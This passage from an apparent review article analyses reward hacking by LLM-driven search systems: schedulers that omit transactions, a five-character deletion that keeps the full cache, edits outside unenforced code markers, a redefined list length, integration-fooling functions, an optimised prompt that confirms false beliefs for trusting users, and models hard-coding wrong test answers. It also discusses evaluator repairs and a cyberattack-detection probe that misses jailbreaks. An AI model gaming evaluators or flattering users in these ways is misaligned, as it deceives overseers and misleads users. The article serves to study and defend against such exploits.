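Running each search longer seems to have mattered less. For AdaEvolve on this task, Oved and colleagues list 38 runs of 40 iterations as the best use of the full budget, and conclude that further iterations are wasted. The exploit probably explains this. If only one of the two runs that found it had done so by iteration 40, a sample of 38 runs would have missed it 5% of the time, and adding iterations or runs would have raised the expected score noticeably. So both runs had probably found it by then, and no later program could beat its score. In that case, the recommended number of iterations reflects how quickly AdaEvolve finds the flaw,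 and is weak evidence of how long a search for good schedulers should take.

### What the exploit does to the ranking

AdaEvolve has the highest average score for a single run, 4,766, so it would come first in an ordinary one-run comparison. To see how much of this lead is real, assume that both exploit runs scored 21,277. (Both programs schedule a single transaction per workload, but Oved and colleagues give the score of only the better one.) The 40 scores add up to 40 × 4,766 = 190,640. Without the two exploit runs, the average of the other 38 is

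(190,640 − 2 × 21,277) / 38 ≈ 3,897,

which puts AdaEvolve last, behind EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. Removing the two runs altogether may seem unfair, because with a sound evaluator they would have produced some other program. But even if both had matched the best complete schedule, AdaEvolve's average would be only 3,921.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption. AdaEvolve would keep first place only if the second exploit had scored less than about 7,700, which corresponds to a makespan of about 130 for three transactions, nearly three times the first exploit's. AdaEvolve's lead at one run therefore almost certainly comes from two runs that did not do the task. The calculation doesn't show which strategy is best, because the other averages may also include incomplete schedules.

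The ranking at 40 runs has the same problem. OpenEvolve overtakes EvoX there, and Oved and colleagues cite this as one example of a ranking that changes with the number of runs, but OpenEvolve's winning program is the one that drops 45 transactions. A fair ranking would compare the best complete schedule from each strategy. Oved and colleagues keep every program that the official evaluator accepts so that their numbers remain comparable with earlier work, and they acknowledge that the leaderboard partly reflects how much work a program leaves out. Their broader argument doesn't depend on this task alone, since the order also reverses on the data-transfer task, which has a different evaluator.

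### Load balancing and cache eviction

Cheng and colleagues had found a similar exploit in a different task. Some LLMs consist partly of many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. An operator spreads the experts over several GPUs and makes extra copies, or replicas, of the busy ones. The search had to write a program that places the replicas. The evaluator rewarded both a fast program and an even load, measured as the average load per GPU divided by the highest. One candidate achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Placing so few experts evenly is much easier, but the placement is useless. The researchers then changed the evaluator to require at least one replica of every expert.

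In the next case, the programs returned too much. An LLM stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers use eviction rules to decide which tokens to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such rules. The evaluator applied each rule and measured the LLM's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks.

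Each rule contained a function that was supposed to return the positions of the k most important tokens. It rearranged all positions so that the top k came last, then took the last k. In two of four runs, the search produced a program with the second step deleted, a change of five characters. The function then returned every position, so the cache stayed complete. The evaluator did not check that the function returned only k positions. On the full benchmark, where a rule should discard 88% of the cache, both programs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for an LLM with no compression.

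The scores were so close to the uncompressed result that Poudel and colleagues became suspicious and inspected which tokens the programs kept. When they restored the missing step, the same two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 69.2 for ChunkKV, an existing human-designed rule.

The deletion appeared again in a longer run of 1,500 iterations, even though the function that selects positions was meant to be locked. The researchers had placed it outside the markers around the editable code. At iteration 1,073 the best program was a legitimate rule that scored 90.7 in a setting where it discarded 83% of the cache. At iteration 1,264 it was replaced by a program that scored 95.6, in which the LLM had removed the same five characters from the selection function.

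The markers had no effect because they were only comments. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not tell the LLM about them, and the code that applied the LLM's edits did not reject changes outside the marked block. By contrast, Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes the code around the editable block as immutable. OpenEvolve copied AlphaEvolve's design, so a user could easily assume that OpenEvolve enforced the boundary too.

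### Which remedies would have worked

A coverage check would have blocked both scheduling exploits with almost no extra work. The evaluator would sort the returned schedule and compare it with the full list of transactions. It must do this for every workload, because OpenEvolve's program returned an incomplete schedule for only one of the three. Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits automated search because correctness is easy to check, and they give the example of checking that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. Such a check is easy to write, but it is hard to notice when one is missing, especially if the scores look normal.

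The check should reject incomplete schedules outright. Multiplying the score by the share of transactions scheduled would reduce AdaEvolve's 21,277 to 213 and OpenEvolve's 4,973 to about 4,230, both below the best complete schedule, but it would not always remove the gain from omitting transactions. A program that dropped only the transactions with the most conflicts could still come out ahead, because its makespan could shrink by a larger proportion than its workload. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving failed programs low scores rather than rejecting them outright, because they may contain useful ideas. That advice makes sense for a syntax error, which doesn't improve a program's score, but it is risky for an omission that improves the measured result.

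Sometimes the exact requirement is harder to state. After finding the missing step, Poudel and colleagues made the evaluator reject any rule that returned the wrong number of positions. However, some rules keep whole chunks of 20 tokens, so they can't always match the target. For these rules, the evaluator checks only that the positions are valid, don't repeat and are the same in number for every prompt in a batch. As described, this would still accept a rule that keeps everything. The researchers also propose a check for rules that keep the whole cache, but a rule that kept 99% of it would pass. A limit of one chunk above the target would be stricter and would still allow for rounding.

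Testing on diverse workloads reduces overfitting to the test cases, but it doesn't replace a missing check. Cheng and colleagues studied a task in which a program schedules jobs on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any time. When they evaluated programs on only one pattern of availability, the highest-scoring programs did worse on other patterns, and a more varied test set reduced this effect. Leaving out transactions, however, works on every workload, so adding more workloads to the transaction-scheduling benchmark would not have prevented that exploit.

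Cheng and colleagues' main recommendation against reward hacking is to restrict what the LLM can edit. They report that exploits are significantly more frequent and more subtle when it rewrites the whole file than when it edits specific passages. On a task about placing models on GPUs, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. On the data-transfer task, the LLM was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes, but a full rewrite omitted some of the data and cut the cost by 90%. The paper gives these examples but no exploit rates for the two methods, so the size of the difference is unclear.

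The recommendation makes sense for exploits of this type, because an LLM that can't edit the memory limit can't delete it. Cheng and colleagues call this correctness by construction. But it only works if the framework enforces the boundary, and the second cache exploit shows that OpenEvolve's markers did not. Poudel and colleagues estimate that a change of about ten lines would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked code. They also suggest adding a sentence about the markers to the prompt, which could prevent accidental violations but would not stop an LLM that ignored it.

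Even with a strictly enforced boundary, exploits can still occur in the code the search is allowed to edit. The scheduling exploits needed no access to the evaluator or the simulator, because the search had to write the function that returns the schedule and wrote one that returned a short schedule. Limiting the size of edits wouldn't have prevented the cache exploits either, because they needed only a five-character deletion. Restricting edits also makes it harder for a search to reach a very different algorithm, so Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with scoped edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

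Oved and colleagues propose using additional runs to test the evaluator. Their 40 runs per strategy exposed a flaw that a smaller study would probably have missed. The extra runs can be affordable. Cheng and colleagues report a cost of under $20 for 100 iterations on transaction scheduling, so 40 such runs would cost less than $800. But 40 runs without an exploit don't rule one out. If each run has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, there is a 13% chance that all 40 will miss it. Whether a flaw shows up also depends on the search strategy. EvoX's best program in 40 runs scheduled every transaction, so a researcher who used only EvoX and examined only that program would have had no reason to doubt the benchmark.

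The test also works only if someone examines the programs. Examining the best program from every run is better than examining only the overall winner, because an extreme exploit at the top can hide subtler ones below it. Automated exploit detectors can do some of this work. Comparing scores with a known limit also helps. Poudel and colleagues caught the first cache exploit this way, because a rule that discards 88% of the cache should not do as well as no compression. For scheduling, one could calculate a minimum makespan for the complete workload and investigate any program that beats it.

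Some of this testing can happen before the search begins. Cheng and colleagues recommend adversarial tests. For the scheduling task, a researcher could write a few bad programs by hand, such as one that returns an empty schedule and one that returns a single transaction. If the evaluator gives either of them a high score, the researcher has found the flaw with only two evaluations. The extra runs are then more useful for finding exploits that nobody thought to write.

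## Evaluator feedback written into the prompt

AlphaEvolve selects parents by score and also prints the scores in the LLM's prompt. Selection spreads an exploit that some program already contains, but feedback in the prompt can make the LLM more likely to write the exploit in the first place. This can happen even without selection, for instance when a model revises a single answer several times in response to a judge's comments.

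### How a frozen model's behaviour changes

A frozen LLM still draws its outputs from p(x | c), so its behaviour changes with the prompt c. In a feedback loop, the prompt changes every round:

x_t ~ p(x | c_t), and then c_{t+1} = c_t + x_t + S(x_t) + F(x_t).

S is the score, F is any written feedback, and the plus signs mean that the system appends text. The function p stays the same, but if a judge gives an essay 6 out of 10 and asks for more vivid detail, the next version will probably contain more of it, whether or not readers want it. After a few rounds, the prompt holds a record of what the judge liked, much as the weights do in reinforcement learning. The record disappears when someone starts a new conversation, unless the system saves it.

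Selection without feedback is more limited, because choosing the best of n outputs makes any particular output at most n times as likely. If an LLM writes a certain exploit once in 100,000 attempts, the best of 100 will be that exploit at most one time in 1,000. A prompt has no such limit, since one sentence describing the exploit could make it the usual answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same comparison using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the best of n outputs, the divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Limiting a prompt's length gives no useful bound, because a short instruction can change behaviour a lot.

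When a model exploits its evaluator in this way without a change to its weights, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. An early study is *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt. It distinguishes output refinement, in which the model uses feedback to rewrite an answer, from policy refinement, in which feedback changes how the model approaches its task. An example of policy refinement is an agent that changes a file's permissions after a "permission denied" error, and then does so for every later file.

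In the study's output-refinement experiment, an LLM repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, using simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. Jane Pan, He He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that the rewriting harmed a second objective. The toxic tweets may well have been more engaging, in which case the evaluator measured engagement correctly but did not account for toxicity. Pan and colleagues looked for the more usual kind of reward hacking, in which the score stops tracking the quality it is supposed to measure.

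### Essays rewritten for a judge

Jane Pan and colleagues had an LLM writer revise each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. A second instance of the same model judged each version, and the writer saw its scores from 1 to 10 and its written suggestions. Writer and judge had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

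The researchers also paid 23 people with a humanities background to score every version using the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions. As a further control, an "offline" judge, which was the same model with the same rubric, scored each version without access to earlier ones. The writer never received its scores.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the revisions much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the judge's scores remained flat. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but the gap was smaller because the human ratings improved in the later rounds.

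One published example, from GPT-3.5, suggests what the judge rewarded. The judge's category scores averaged 5.8 for a student's essay about leading a school choral-speaking team, 7.6 for the first revision and 8.6 for the second. The second revision changed the wind from howling "loudly" to howling "relentlessly" and added a closing moral about motivation and collaboration. In the next round the writer returned the same text word for word, but the judge's average fell to 8.0, so some of the movement in the scores is noise.

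Jane Pan and colleagues tested the effect of shared context by letting the writer and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds. The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when both saw the same number of rounds, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the divergence was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both instances to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the judge mistakes for improvements.

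Essays that exploited GPT-3.5's blind spots should have fooled the offline judge too, but its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation seems instead to come from the history in the online judge's prompt. A judge given its earlier suggestions may raise the score when the essay follows them, even if the essay is no better. If so, though, a judge with three rounds of history should have inflated its scores regardless of what the writer saw, and in that setting the gap was not significant. With only 23 essays per setting, a real gap could easily have gone undetected, so the evidence on shared context is weaker than the evidence for inflation. In either case, the remedy is to have a judge without any history score the final version.

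Newer models also follow bad feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs programming problems with some wrong test cases among the correct ones. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed. In one example, the first program passed every correct test, including 16 hidden ones, and failed only the two wrong tests. The model then rewrote the program to satisfy a wrong test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way, sometimes by hard-coding the wrong answer.

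The evaluator was wrong by design, so this doesn't replicate the essay experiment. A human programmer would also look for a bug after a failed test, but the problem statement was still in the prompt, and a more careful model could have used it to reject the test. Chen and colleagues found that training on examples with wrong feedback made models more robust, though they consider the remaining problem significant.

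### Instructions that copy the judge's vocabulary

A prompt optimiser refines a policy by rewriting the instructions that a model will follow on all later inputs, so it can make this kind of drift permanent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such optimisers in production, mostly for contract and compliance review, with models released in 2026.

On one compliance task, an agent had to flag clauses that broke a policy and explain why. An LLM judge passed an explanation if it agreed with the reasons a human reviewer had written. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

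These percentages rest on few cases, since the compliance suites had at most 19 each. At that size, 23.1% requires 13 cases and 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15, so the two rates can't come from the same set of cases unless they pool several suites. The size of the increase is therefore unclear, but the boilerplate itself is good evidence of what the optimiser was doing.

In another incident, a data-import error had labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant. The agent correctly reported that one of them lacked required tax clauses, but the judge relied on the label and marked this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, so one wrong label made the agent worse for every later contract. The fault was in the labels, not the judge. Anyone who compared the old and new prompts could have seen the deletion, which would have been harder to spot as a change in a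 model's weights.

Wahi now limits what the optimiser can see. A coordinating agent gives it a diagnosis of the failed training cases but withholds the results on held-out cases. On the largest suite, one optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are encouraging, although 10.5 points is only two cases. The optimiser still receives feedback from a second LLM that reviews its edits, and it remembers the objections when it redrafts a rejected edit. Wahi acknowledges that the optimiser can learn to satisfy this reviewer instead of improving the agent.

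### GEPA and readable exploits

GEPA, one of the frameworks in the EvoTrace data, is also a widely studied prompt optimiser. It uses LLMs in two roles, executor and optimiser. The executor attempts a batch of training examples under the current instructions, and an evaluator scores the attempts. The optimiser then reads the examples, responses and scores and writes new instructions. GEPA keeps the instructions that score best and repeats the process.

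The optimiser has to infer why an attempt failed, and it can be wrong. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The agent got worse at what the benchmark measures, so this was a failure to optimise rather than reward hacking. A bad result after prompt optimisation therefore doesn't by itself show that the optimiser exploited its evaluator.

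When GEPA does exploit an evaluator, it has to store the strategy as text. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (updated June 2026), tested whether people could use this text to find the exploit. In their sycophancy setting, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles are tracking them. The executor also sees memories of each user's past conversations, which show that some users followed AI advice without question, while others checked it or consulted professionals. The researchers deliberately used a flawed reward that favoured agreeing with the trusting users' false beliefs, to imitate what can happen when developers train a model on user approval.

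One optimised prompt sets out the exploit as a procedure. It instructs the model to first check the memories to find out how the user treats advice. If the user consults doctors or lawyers, the model should attribute the suspicion to stress or a cognitive error. If the user acts on advice without review, the model should confirm the suspicion and cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. The prompt also specifies a serious tone and plenty of bold type.

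Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. In the sycophancy setting, these models only sometimes stated in their chains of thought that the user's belief was false, and very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust. The other two settings were a multiple-choice test with hints pointing to wrong answers and a word game in which the model lost points for admitting its mistakes. In all three, GEPA's prompts described frequent exploits more reliably than the trained models' chains of thought did. The comparison somewhat favours GEPA, because the researchers chose settings in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing.

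Biddulph and Carroll then "sanitised" the prompts by having an LLM delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. A shortened sycophancy prompt was left with only the advice to cite the lack of scientific evidence, mention psychology and stress, and recommend professional help. Sanitising generally lowered the score that GEPA had optimised, raised the score for the behaviour they wanted, and reduced the rate of exploits. They conclude that the prompts keep legitimate gains after the exploit is removed. They could measure this because they had planted the flaw and knew what correct behaviour looked like. People running an ordinary search may not know this.

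A readable prompt is useful evidence only if the exploit is written in it. The exploit may be missing if, for example, the executor already has the bad habit. In an early version of the word game, the instructions asked for a ruthless critique, but the executor often wrote none even before GEPA had changed anything, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to skip it. The researchers noticed this and changed the task to demand as many objections as possible to each phrase.

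Harmless-looking text can also bring the exploit back. Some sanitised prompts still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which was enough to make the model validate users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Another prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy answers more often from hints that looked like grading scripts. Someone who knew about the exploit might find these phrases suspicious, but a first-time reader could easily miss them.

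Wahi's attempts to improve an LLM judge of code quality are another example of how hard it is to predict behaviour from instructions. Four rounds of sensible changes, such as stricter definitions and rules for known defects, did not improve agreement with the reference scores. Exact agreement then rose from 23 to 28 of 54 repositories when the judge used the same rubric but gave its reasons before its score instead of after it.

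GEPA may also fail to find an exploit that reinforcement learning would find. In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as the trained model, though showing GEPA examples from a trained model narrowed the gap. An exploit in GEPA's instructions gives developers good reason to repair the evaluator before training on it, but they still need to check the model's outputs when the instructions show no exploit.

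### Shown, hidden and shuffled scores

None of this proves that feedback in the prompt causes the drift. GEPA and Wahi's optimiser both select prompts by score, so selection alone might have favoured the exploits. The essay experiment comes closer because it involved no selection. But it had no control in which the writer revised its essays without a judge, and five rounds of rewriting might make an essay worse even without feedback.

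A proper test would keep the LLM, the evaluator and the selection rule the same and change only what the prompt contains:

| Condition | How the search chooses parents | What the LLM sees |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | By true score | Earlier programs with their own scores and comments |
| Hidden | By true score | The same kind of programs in random order, without scores or comments |
| Shuffled | By true score | Earlier programs with scores and comments that belong to other programs |
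| Independent sampling | No parents | The task description only |

Every condition would get the same budget, and the researchers would score the resulting programs on a holdout and inspect them for exploits. If feedback causes drift, the gap between evaluator and holdout scores should be larger when the prompt includes true scores than when it includes none. The shuffled condition would test whether the information in the scores matters. An LLM might write more aggressive programs just because the prompt contains numbers to beat, in which case shuffled scores would have about the same effect as true ones.

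A prompt that hides the scores still contains information from the evaluator. The parents are in the prompt because they scored well, so their code shows the LLM what the evaluator rewards. The order of the programs can also reveal which did better, as it does in FunSearch's prompts, so the condition with hidden scores needs a random order.

Shuffled feedback will probably also make the search worse at everything, including finding exploits, because the scores are wrong. A lower exploit rate could then just mean that the search made less progress. To account for this, the researchers should also compare programs that reached the same public score.

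The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. AdaEvolve found the one-transaction schedule in about 5% of its runs. Detecting a drop to half that rate, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 900 runs per condition. If an exploit appeared in 20% of runs, 200 per condition would be enough. At Cheng and colleagues' cost of under $20 per run, the first three conditions would cost less than $12,000. A researcher could plant a flaw that is easy enough to find, as Biddulph and Carroll did, or use EvoReplay to replace the context at single steps of recorded runs.

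Several papers have hidden feedback from an LLM, mainly to test whether the feedback improves performance. *RoboMorph* (2024), which uses an LLM to design robot bodies, found that showing scores helped only slightly and could reduce diversity, because the search overfitted to the top designs. In *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (2024), by contrast, GPT-4 did worse on standard numerical problems when the prompt left out the scores. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) removed a judge's written suggestions but kept its numerical score, and the result on a plotting benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30. Comments evidently carry useful information that a number doesn't, which also gives an LLM more information to use if the judge is wrong.

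The closest match to the hidden condition is an experiment in *PINNForge* (2026), a system that searches for neural networks that solve physics equations. One variant withholds execution results from the LLM but still uses parents in the search, with the same number of candidates and training budget. A second variant keeps the feedback and removes the parents. This design would test for drift if it also included shuffled scores and a holdout.

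### Independent sampling

Independent sampling removes both parent selection and feedback. The LLM writes each program from the task description alone, and the researchers keep the best one. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) tests this baseline on five tasks, comparing 8,000 independent programs per task from GPT-5 mini with 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve.

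Earlier comparisons usually gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of programs. But evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, mostly because its prompts included earlier programs, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal tokens, sampling gets nearly six times as many attempts on average. When the researchers compared the two with equal tokens and removed exploits, evolutionary search beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle, it won by 23% to 28%.

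For many tasks, then, the feedback seems to add little to the score, but a small percentage can matter. On circle packing, the advantage was between 1% and 4%. For 26 circles, 4% of the best score is about 0.1, while OpenEvolve's and AlphaEvolve's results differ by only 0.001. The comparison also stopped when the samples ran out, at about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' total budget. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so longer searches would probably favour evolution.

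The result also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolutionary search won by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks, and by more than 50% on the data-transfer task, where GPT-5 mini had shown almost no difference. To find out whether feedback is worth its risks, a team will have to run the baseline on its own task with its own model.

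Independent sampling also selects by score, so it can find exploits, but it can't build on them. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Independent samples would have kept producing the exploit at its original rate. Comparing the search with sampling doesn't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the parent programs, because an LLM that sees an exploit in a parent can copy it without knowing its score.

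It is also unclear whether feedback helped the search find the exploit. AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 was 5.06 times the best result from sampling. The best independent program therefore scored about 4,200, so the sample can't have contained the one-transaction schedule. But only 3 of 120 evolutionary runs ended with an incomplete schedule as their best program, which is about one discovery per 8,000 programs. If each independent sample had the same chance of finding the exploit, a set of 8,000 would miss it 37% of the time. A set of 80,000 would almost certainly contain it, and would use about as many tokens as two of the 40-run experiments.

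## Evaluators repaired by their users: AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

People change the evaluator whenever they find a search exploiting it, whereas a controlled experiment on feedback would keep it fixed. Human repair is slower than the other feedback channels, but it can change the effective objective more than a prompt or an archive can, because it replaces the score S with a new one, S′.

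Scores from before and after a repair aren't comparable. Suppose the best program of one run scores 90 under S, and after a repair the best program of the next run scores 70 under S′. The second program may be much better, because the first might score only 10 under S′. In that case, a chart that joins the two runs would show a decline even though the programs had improved.

Repairs also say little about the flaws that nobody has found. Suppose that each run exploits a given flaw with probability p, that people notice the exploit with probability d, and that they always fix what they notice. The flaw then survives n runs with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. Take an evaluator with ten conspicuous flaws (d = 90%) and ten subtle ones (d = 10%), and let p be 20% for all of them. Ten rounds of repair have this effect:

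| Expected number | Before repairs | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous flaws | 10 | 1.4 |
| Subtle flaws | 10 | 8.2 |
| Exploits per run that people notice | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Exploits per run that people miss | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The number of exploits that people notice falls by 80%, while the number they miss falls by only 25%. Someone who judged the evaluator by how few exploits people now notice would think it far sounder than it is.

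### Two thousand experiments by mathematicians

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. Repairing the evaluator was a normal part of using the system. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, partly because they kept restarting. They would launch a short exploratory run, see what it did, change the setup and start again, and only later let a run continue for several days.

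One participant reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." A Python program can do this by defining its own kind of list and choosing what number the standard length function returns for it. If an evaluator checked each point in a list and then used the list's length as the score, a modified list could hold ten valid points but have a stated length of 1,000. Every point would pass the check, and the score would be 1,000.

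This exploit works even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, because the evaluator gets the length from the candidate's own object. An obvious repair is to reject anything that isn't an ordinary list. A more general one is to run the candidate in a separate process and have it write its answer as plain numbers to a file for the evaluator to read. This also blocks undiscovered tricks that depend on the candidate's code running inside the evaluator.

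AlphaEvolve's developers had seen many exploits, so they wrote the common patterns into a prompt for a critique agent, an LLM that reviews the experiment before the search begins. The user first runs the starting program and the evaluation function in a sandbox, and the agent then looks for known weaknesses in the setup. A full search can take several days, so finding a flaw at this stage can save a lot of time.

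According to the study, the agent was effective at identifying common exploits, and participants found it helpful. Exploits were still common once the searches were running. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The study doesn't report how many flaws the agent found or missed, and it acknowledges that evidence for its diagnostic tools is limited. One would expect this result from a list of known patterns. The agent saves people from repeating old mistakes, but the exploits it misses are disproportionately new.

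A new repair could also delete an earlier one. Many participants relied on an AI assistant to write their evaluators, and one complained that asking it to update a single function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". The mathematicians who rarely write code would be the least likely to notice the damage, since they mostly judged results by the score chart, the constructions and pictures of them.

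Some changes to an evaluator are meant to guide the search rather than block exploits. In one conversation, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The score counted hyperplanes, which gave no sign of whether the search was getting closer to a better solution. The AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit, so that five hyperplanes that cut almost every edge might score better than six that cut them all. The mathematician pointed out that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They discussed a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

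The new score is easier for the search to improve, but it no longer measures what the mathematician wants, because a better score might come from a solution that leaves an edge uncut. The simplest safeguard is to report the best complete solution separately. Another participant asked for such a metric, "the best score that has no violations".

### A function that fools numerical integration

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve is a good example of a numerical weakness. For a non-negative function f, define

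R(f) = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)².

The numerator measures how much f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, at whichever shift makes the overlap smallest. Mathematicians want to know how large R(f) can get. They have proved that it can't exceed 0.411. The best known function reaches about 0.37, so any function with a higher R(f) would be a new result.

The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. They report that it always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. They don't print the function, but one that would work is easy to construct.

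A function that equals 1 on an interval of length 2 and 0 elsewhere has an integral of 2. Its overlap is smallest at t = 1, where it is 1, so R(f) = 1/4. An evaluator might estimate the integral in the denominator by sampling f at points 0.01 apart. If f drops to 0.1 in a very narrow slit around each sample point, the true integral is still almost 2, but every sample is 0.1, so the evaluator's estimate is 0.2. The denominator is the square of the integral, so it comes out 100 times too small. If the evaluator uses different sample points for the numerator and gets that roughly right, the score will be about 25, or 60 times the proven maximum.

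More sample points wouldn't solve the problem, because the search could make more slits. Georgiev and colleagues instead propose to restrict the candidates to bounded step functions with a fixed step width h. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the heights of the steps, the integral is exactly h(a₁ + a₂ + …). When the shift is a whole number of steps, k, the overlap is exactly

h(a₁a₁₊ₖ + a₂a₂₊ₖ + …).

Between two such shifts the overlap changes linearly, so its minimum must be at one of them (provided that 1/h is a whole number). The evaluator can therefore compute R(f) exactly, apart from rounding, from a finite list of sums, without missing a lower overlap between sample points.

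The researchers didn't return to this problem to try the repair, but they had used step functions on the related problems in the same group and improved the known bound on every one. The repair also changes what the search can find, since the function behind the 0.37 result is a smooth curve that goes to infinity at both ends. This matters little here, because narrow steps can approximate such a curve closely.

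Georgiev and colleagues compared two verifiers on another problem, in which AlphaEvolve had to construct a function whose last sign change came as early as possible. One verifier used floating-point arithmetic, which is fast but rounds numbers, so it can miss a sign change where the function is close to zero. The researchers call this verifier leaky. The other used exact fractions and was more reliable but slower. A search can use the fast verifier to reject poor candidates, as long as someone checks the best ones with the exact verifier before announcing a result.

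An unexpected result may be a discovery rather than an exploit. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the researchers thought they knew which pairs of constants made an inequality true, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding counterexamples for all the others. AlphaEvolve's results indicated that the inequality also held for some pairs they had excluded. When they examined its polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the effect of their condition that the roots must sum to zero. If they had assumed that the evaluator was at fault and adjusted it until it agreed with them, they would have missed this discovery.

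### AlphaEvolve as a designer of monitors

AlphaEvolve has also helped design a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. These probes are meant to detect whether a user is asking Google's Gemini for help with a cyberattack. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

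The search optimised the probe's accuracy on labelled prompts. It didn't train Gemini to avoid detection, as a penalty based on the probe's output could. The risk was that the search would fit the evaluator's data and weights and produce a probe that worked less well elsewhere.

AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and evaluated about 2,500 architectures. The researchers selected one program from early in the run and one from the end, retrained both on their final training data and compared them with the original design:

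| Error on the test data | Attention probe | Early AlphaEvolve program | Final AlphaEvolve program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.88% | 7.79% | 4.76% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 9.98% | 9.28% | 9.74% |
| Missed jailbreaks | 2.40% | 42.28% | 11.28% |

The search made the probe much better at handling long prompts, which its score included, but the score did not include jailbreaks (attack prompts altered to get past a model's defences). The early program missed 42% of jailbreaks, compared with 2% for the probe it came from. The final program recovered most of this loss but was still worse than the original. Each column describes a single trained probe, and results varied between training runs, so the search may not have caused the whole difference. The overall error fell steadily across the three designs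 and did not reveal the rise in missed jailbreaks.

The researchers also think that noise caused part of the large early improvement in the search's score. Some random initialisations of a probe do better than others on a particular mix of errors, and the search selected for those initialisations. The researchers reduced this effect by training each candidate several times. By the search's own measure, the run closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one, but in the final comparison the error fell by little more than a quarter.

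Late in the run, the best programs began to contain odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues suggest that these came from one of their prompts, which had asked the LLM for a "crazy idea" that nobody else would think of. The comments therefore aren't evidence of an exploit.

They did find an exploit in a separate search, in which AlphaEvolve optimised a prompt for generating jailbreaks. The evaluator counted a missing response from the target model as a success. Some candidate prompts produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, and therefore scored well without persuading the model to do anything. The researchers mitigated the problem by counting a missing response as a failure.

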